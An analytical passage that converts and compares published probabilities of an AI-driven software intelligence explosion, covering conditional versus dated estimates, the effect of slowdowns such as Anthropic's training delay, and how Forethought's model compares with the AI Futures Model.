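| 2029 to 2035 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Later or never | 0.3 | – | – |

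The probability of an explosion by 2035 is $0.14+0.25=0.39$. Full automation by 2035 has a probability of 0.7, so the probability of an explosion given automation by then is $0.39/0.7$, or about 0.56.

That 56% is an average over early and late automation, so using it for the early period alone gives the wrong answer. Multiplying it by the 0.2 probability of automation by 2028 gives 0.11, when the right figure is 0.14. Applying the 70% for early automation to the whole period produces a larger error, giving 0.49 instead of 0.39.

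The example makes explosions more likely after early automation because Forethought and the AI Futures Project both have reasons to expect this. In the AI Futures Model, strong feedback is about twice as common in runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027 as in all runs, so a forecaster who used the overall share for 2027 would underestimate the chance of strong feedback by about half. If Kokotajlo's doubts about this link are justified, the error could be smaller, or the overall share could be an overestimate.

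### From a dated probability back to a conditional one

If an explosion requires full automation, the formula also works in reverse:

$$P(E\mid A)=\frac{P(E)}{P(A)}$$

A dated probability of 20% for an explosion implies a conditional probability of 60% if $P(A)$, the probability of full automation by that date, is one third. If $P(A)$ is 80%, the same 20% implies a conditional probability of only 25%. The conditional probability can never be lower than the dated one, because $P(A)$ is at most one. Because an explosion requires full automation, it is incoherent to give an explosion 20% and full automation 15%.

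Erdil's 10–20% and Forethought's 60% are for different events. Erdil's figure is also dated, while Forethought's is conditional, but the gap between them may not be only a disagreement about when full automation will arrive. Erdil's explosion produces about ten years of progress in six months, far more than the three years in one year behind the 60%. Forethought's simulation produces ten years of progress within four months in 12% of runs and within a year in 18%, so the share for six months must be between 12% and 18%.

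Once the events are matched, Erdil, the sceptic, may be more confident than Forethought that full automation leads to an extreme explosion. If Erdil agreed with Forethought about what follows full automation, the low end of Erdil's range would require the probability of full automation by late 2029 to be at least $0.10/0.18$, or 56%, and the high end would require a probability above 100%. But Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If that refers to AI research, Erdil's probability of full automation by late 2029 is below 50%, so the conditional probability of an extreme explosion must be above 20% at the low end of the range and above 40% at the high end.

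There are several possible explanations for this discrepancy. The 2040 date may be for automating much more than AI research, which would allow a higher $P(A)$. Erdil may think that AI research will be automated by 2029 only if the feedback loop is very strong, in which case an explosion would usually follow. Or the 10–20% may be too rough for this kind of calculation.

No choice of $P(A)$ can settle the factual disagreement about experiments and compute. Forethought expects an explosion to last for at least several factors of ten, while Erdil and Barnett doubted that it would get past the first.

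### Whether anybody slows down

Several of these estimates, including Forethought's, also assume that people let the explosion happen. The AI Futures Project did not make its forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible until August 2026. Before that, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. So it isn't clear which assumption some of its older figures were based on.

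Unlike a fixed stock of chips, the absence of a slowdown is something that may really happen, so it can have a probability. Suppose the 0.39 from the worked example assumes no slowdown, there is a 70% chance of that, and a slowdown would cut the probability of an explosion by 2035 to 0.1. The overall probability is then

$$0.7\times0.39+0.3\times0.1\approx0.30$$

Anthropic's training delay is a small real case of an event that no model of the returns to research could have predicted. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the delay in an essay presented as the second part of a September call for slower AI development. The company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,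 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that it is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect of a delay depends on which research stops. If all AI research stopped for six weeks during the year after full automation, the three years of progress would have to happen in the other 46 weeks. At a constant pace, the speed-up needed would rise from 6 to 6.8, and the share of Forethought's draws that reach it would fall from 60% to 56%. Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its smaller-scale research, so the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

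Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research, which would affect the feedback loop directly. Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The delays are shorter in the model because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

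A four-month delay is still enough to change a forecast with a deadline. If a forecaster gave superintelligence a 24% chance of arriving during 2028, spread evenly over the year, a delay of 126 days would move about 8 percentage points of that probability past the end of 2028. The probability of superintelligence within one year of an Automated Coder would also fall, unless the forecaster delayed the start of that one-year period too. A condition with no deadline, such as Tadepalli's, wouldn't change.

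A longer slowdown would matter far more, and people who want one disagree about how long it should be. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination. A forecaster who expects governments to agree with Lifland should give a much lower probability of an explosion by 2030 than one who expects a series of short delays, even if the two agree on every model input.

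Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. An enforced limit of two years' worth of progress per year would by definition rule out Forethought's event, no matter how high the returns to research were.

### The *AI 2027* yardstick

Forethought and the AI Futures Project have both compared their models with AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which estimated how long AI would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, assuming the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the forecast's median, and the AI Futures Model gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast.

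The AI Futures Project's model has the weaker feedback loop of the two, though a reader might naturally conclude the opposite.

Comparing the loops takes one conversion. After full automation in Forethought's simulation, research speed is proportional to $S^p$, just as taste is proportional to $S^m$ in the AI Futures Model. The formula for how long each doubling of research speed takes, compared with the one before, therefore becomes

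$$b=2^{1/r-1}$$

where $r$ is Forethought's version, which already allows for fixed compute. The figures for Forethought in the middle three rows below apply this formula to the range of $r$ at full automation.

| | Forethought | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Median returns to research | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last, at the median | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Share of runs in which doublings get shorter | 58% | 38% |
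| Share in which each takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last | 25% | 17% |
| Chance of matching or beating *AI 2027*'s median speed | about 20% | 38% |

(The two 1.2s in the table have opposite meanings. Forethought's is a return above one, so progress accelerates, while the AI Futures Model's means that each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.)

Forethought has the stronger feedback in every row except the last, where it has the lower chance. Several differences could explain the reversal:

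- **Compute.** The *AI 2027* forecast assumed no growth in compute, and so does Forethought's simulation. The AI Futures Model lets compute grow, so some of its 38% comes from takeoffs that keep up with *AI 2027* only because of new chips.
- **Fading returns.** In Forethought's simulation, $r$ starts to fall with the first doubling. The AI Futures Model also has ultimate limits, but they usually make little difference before superintelligence.
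- **Starting point.** The AI Futures Project counts from a superhuman coder, which may still lag behind people in research taste. Forethought counts from AI that can do all the research, though it considers this AI probably closer to *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder than to its superhuman researcher. According to *AI 2027*, the coder would make software progress 5 times as fast and the researcher would make it 417 times as fast, so even a small mismatch could matter a lot.
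- **Finishing point.** The AI Futures Project asks when AI becomes superintelligent. Forethought measures years of progress and has to convert them into abilities.

The dates also differ, since the *AI 2027* forecast was for a superhuman coder in March 2027, while the 38% covers runs in which one arrives at any time. In the AI Futures Model, earlier arrival is associated with stronger feedback, so counting only runs in which the coder arrives in 2027 would probably give a figure above 38%.

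The 38% is also a year old and predates the AI Futures Project's August update, which made takeoff somewhat slower by allowing for training time. But Lifland also raised two inputs for research taste after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research: how quickly AI's taste improves, and how much more valuable a top researcher's choices are than a median researcher's. If nothing else in the December formula has changed, each doubling in the median case now takes about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. The 38% could now be higher or lower, depending on whether training time or the new taste inputs have the larger effect.

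So comparing the 20% with the 38% doesn't show which group is more confident in a software intelligence explosion. The 58% and the 38% in the third row are more useful, because both describe a feedback loop on fixed compute after full automation. They still don't match exactly, because the AI Futures Project's figure counts only improvements in taste, while Forethought's counts any improvement equivalent to having more researchers.

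### What only the forecasters can supply

A few conversions need no further information. Lifland gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of an Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which marks full automation, can't arrive before an Automated Coder, and in the model it comes before superintelligence. So if superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder, it also arrives within a year of the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland's probability of superintelligence within a year of full automation should therefore be at least 30%, but we can't tell from the published figures how much higher it is.

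Davidson's 10–40% and Ho's 15% are both probabilities of a roughly 100,000-fold improvement in a year, which equals between four and five years of progress at the recent pace. Between 40% and 50% of Forethought's draws would reach that if the speed-up from full automation persisted. If Ho's figure also assumes full automation, Ho is far more sceptical than Forethought about the same event.

Only the forecasters can fill most of the other gaps. Making Erdil's estimate conditional would require his probability that AI research will be fully automated by late 2029. Greenblatt's 50% would need a deadline and a probability that developers go ahead if an explosion is feasible. A median date for full automation and a single conditional probability aren't enough to calculate the probability of an explosion by a given date. That calculation needs, for each period, the probability of automation in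 that period and the probability of an explosion afterward.

Tadepalli's 49% is not tied to a time frame or a degree of belief. Putting dates on the runs would require a starting pace and a starting level of automation.

Turning the 49% into a belief would require judgements about what the model leaves out. Halstead made judgements of this kind in the August forecast. The AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead thought was too confident and lowered to 60%. For the time from there to AI that dominates top experts, Halstead capped each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum to allow for unknown bottlenecks. Another forecaster could easily choose different numbers, so nobody can make these adjustments on Tadepalli's behalf.

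Differences in compute assumptions are the hardest to remove. Forethought's 60% assumes no new chips, so Forethought would have to rerun its simulation with growing compute to make the estimate comparable to forecasts that include them. Lifland's 60% for superintelligence within three years includes the effects of new chips and the automation of the wider economy, and only Lifland can say how much lower it would be without them.
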